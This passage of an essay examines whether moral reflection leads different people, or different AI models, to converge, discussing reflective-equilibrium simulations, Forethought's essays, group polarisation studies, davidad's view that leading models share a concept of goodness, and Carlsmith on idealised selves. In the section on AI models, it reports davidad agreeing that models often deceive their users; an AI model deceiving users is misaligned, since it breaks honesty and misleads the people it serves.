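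Kelly and McGrath argued that people might fail to agree because they start from different judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that even people who share a rule and intuitions, and consider cases in the same order, can diverge if there is a little randomness in how they resolve conflicts. They diverge more when they see the cases in different orders.

This result is important, but the simulation may exaggerate the problem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simplified it in several ways to guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that this guarantee may make it harder for people to reach the same one. If the sisters could reopen the bicycle case, they might undo some of the effects of an early choice. They might also agree more if they talked, which nobody in the simulation does. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that discussion would help, and point to courts,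 where judges follow earlier decisions. Precedent does help judges agree, but what they agree on may depend on which case reached court first.

### When the program considers everything at once

Order matters less in the formal model by Beisbart and colleagues, where a program compares every possible theory, then every possible set of commitments. One starting point can lead to several results only if ties are broken at random. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses this model to test whether different starting commitments lead to the same result.

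Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of arguments about seven sentences and gave each network two random sets of starting commitments. He counted only full equilibria, the model's strictest standard of success. Slightly more than half of the 26,000 starting sets led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those sets led to exactly one.

Two different starting points led to the same result much less often. In 2,444 networks, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of these networks. That is still far more often than expected by chance.

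Freivogel then looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. A set that contradicts itself can't be compatible with any other, and full equilibria never contradict themselves, so some of the increase came from removing contradictions within each set rather than from the sets becoming more similar. A more direct measure of similarity, from 0 to 1, rose on average from 0.46 to 0.57.

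The program also made about 17% of the initially compatible pairs of people incompatible. This happened when the only theories that fitted both people's commitments were complicated, so each person adopted a simpler theory that contradicted the other's.

More often, the preference for simple theories with broad implications brought people together. Freivogel changed the weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness to see how much difference this made:

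| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same single result | Compatible pairs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 23% |

He explains the agreement by saying that few theories are both simple and broad, which leaves people less room to disagree. This is plausible, but agreement that results from having few options doesn't make the shared theory more likely to be true.

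Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify almost anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 networks and ran the program from all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each. In a typical network, about 870 of these sets led to full equilibria, but they reached only 22 different ones. The process therefore ruled out most views. Yet in every network, each of the seven sentences was true according to one equilibrium and false according to another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified views but not just any view, and that people who discover they have reached different ones have a reason to think again. A team choosing a value target also has to know what to do if thinking again doesn't resolve the disagreement.

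Both simulations suggest that a shared method doesn't guarantee a shared result. Freivogel is more optimistic partly because he gives credit for partial agreement, and partly because the order of cases doesn't affect his program. But if a machine working on someone's whole moral outlook had to save computation by changing a few beliefs at a time, the order of those changes could affect the result, as it did for Baumgaertner and Lassiter's ten people.

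### Whether people's views would come together

Both simulations used artificial views, but real people already agree about a lot. They want to be healthy, reasonably well off, and free to run their own lives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this existing agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after long reflection.

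People who disagree about what is good can still agree on what to do, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life good can support building a hospital, and so can someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants. But they might disagree if technology could redesign minds. The first might favour a state of constant bliss with hardly any desires, while the second might think such a life nearly worthless.

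People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. They genuinely agree with other Americans, but not because everyone reflected separately and reached the same conclusion.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they take. After a hundred miles, a small difference in direction could leave them far apart. The comparison explains why present agreement may not last, but it depends on people choosing their directions at least partly at random. Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that careful thinkers are guided towards those truths, and so in the same direction.

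Many countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, which could be evidence that different starting points lead to the same values. But Forethought offers other explanations for the spread of liberal values, such as who won the major wars, or which values suited industrial economies. Even if the progress was real, whatever caused it may not continue to produce progress. Many oppressed groups won their rights by organising and protesting, which chickens on factory farms can't do. Future people might also create digital minds that never complain about how they are treated.

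AI could remove much of today's disagreement by correcting factual mistakes and pointing out bad arguments. Forethought accepts this, but expects people to start with different values and ask their AI advisers for different kinds of reflection. A summary of its argument, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, calls widespread convergence "pretty unlikely". It seems right not to count on convergence, though nobody has observed people reflecting under anything like these conditions.

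Experiments suggest that the views people reach through discussion depend on whom they talk to. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and small groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Discussion generally brought the views of each group's members closer together, but it also made the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based partly on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so its result could depend on which people are grouped together.

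### Whether AI models have found the same idea of good

Language models might provide a different kind of evidence, since several companies train them separately. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange from 2026, the AI researcher davidad argues that the leading models have come to understand a single concept of goodness instead of merely copying human values. Davidad thinks this happened between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and find more coherent versions of them. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad adds that present systems are probably "in the right basin", meaning that they are still flawed but likely to improve from here.

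The other participant in the exchange sees no sign of such an attractor. Models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and long conversations may reflect people's own outlook back to them. Davidad agrees that models often deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam. On this view, the important thing is that practice can correct the student's mistakes.

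The comparison is reasonable, but a calculus teacher can check answers against a key. Davidad doesn't think existing benchmarks measure the concept well, and he relies partly on his long experience talking to models. The two participants also disagreed about how much moral weight an embryo has in the first weeks of pregnancy, so they could hardly have agreed on how to mark a model's answer.

Agreement between models would be weak evidence in any case, because companies train them on much of the same text and reward similar behaviour. When Mahbub and colleagues searched for coherent labels, they also found separate outlooks for Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that one model can hold several coherent views. A better test would train models on texts from very different moral traditions, have each one revise its views, and measure whether those views moved closer together. If they did,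 the agreement would be harder to attribute to the models' training texts.

### What agreement would prove

Agreement counts for more when people judge independently. Suppose two judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 36 ÷ 52, or about 69%. If the second judge just copies the first, that chance stays at 60%.

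A shared bias is worse. If something in both judges' upbringing lowers each one's chance of being right to 40%, then when they agree, they are right only about 31% of the time (16 ÷ 52). The Greeks' agreement about death in battle may have come from such a bias.

A procedure can also create agreement by removing whatever people disagreed about. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, ten people with the same starting rule and no intuitions would always agree, even if the rule were terrible, because nothing could make them change it. Carlsmith raises the more disturbing possibility that some idea is so good at taking over minds that every version of a person who tries to learn everything eventually comes to believe it. All his idealised selves would then agree, but he would have no reason to trust them.

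Convergence is better evidence when people begin far apart, learn from different sources and use different methods, and when nothing in the procedure pushes them towards one answer. It is also better evidence if the procedure sometimes fails to produce agreement, since a method that always produces it can't distinguish good views from bad ones. But even very different people share human brains and an evolutionary history. If they agree that human suffering matters more than that of other animals, this may be because the view is correct or because they are all human.

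### If reflection leads to different places

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If Alice and Bob reflected for centuries and still disagreed about whether people may eat animals, a realist would normally conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, or that their method wasn't good enough. Kelly and McGrath describe this reasoning when they say that a good method should lead people who follow it perfectly to agree over time. According to Baumgaertner and Lassiter, the philosopher Michael Smith seems to go further and hold that moral realism is true only if rational people would converge. On that view, lasting disagreement would count against the existence of moral truths as well as the method.

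Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept after the right kind of reflection. If Alice and Bob both reflected this way without mistakes and still disagreed, a constructivist could say that each is right by the standard their own reflection produced, or that the question has no single answer. More reflection wouldn't settle the disagreement, because there would be no further moral truth to discover.

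A realist has reason to keep searching for the right answer and to make sure that people can still correct the AI, whereas a constructivist has more reason to look for a fair compromise. Alice and Bob's disagreement doesn't show which view is right, since we would see the same disagreement either way.

Carlsmith considers what a single person should do if his idealised selves disagree. They would probably still agree on some things. For example, Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely call that a mistake. Where the selves disagree, he thinks a person may have to choose which of them to follow, with no further standard for which choice is right.

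He reaches this view by working out what the alternative implies. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do if she had all the facts. Once she has all the facts and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation, which is what she is trying to decide. Neither more information nor a prediction of her choice can help her, so at some point she simply has to choose.

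Carlsmith thinks people would keep this freedom even if all their idealised selves agreed. One of his friends was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that ideal self.

One might reply that betting on convergence is always safer. If the procedures agree, a person gains by deferring to them, and if they don't, she loses nothing because no result is better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this is true only for someone with few settled values. A mother who is sure she should care for her children has something to lose by deferring to a procedure that weakens that conviction.

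Carlsmith's view is appealing for one person's life, because the person who chooses has to live with the choice. It helps programmers much less when they choose among extrapolations of humankind, since billions of other people would have to live with the result. Those people could fairly ask for a say, even if no standard could show that the programmers had chosen wrongly. Forethought also thinks a very good future is most likely to come through trade and compromise between groups whose values only partly converge, rather than through agreement.
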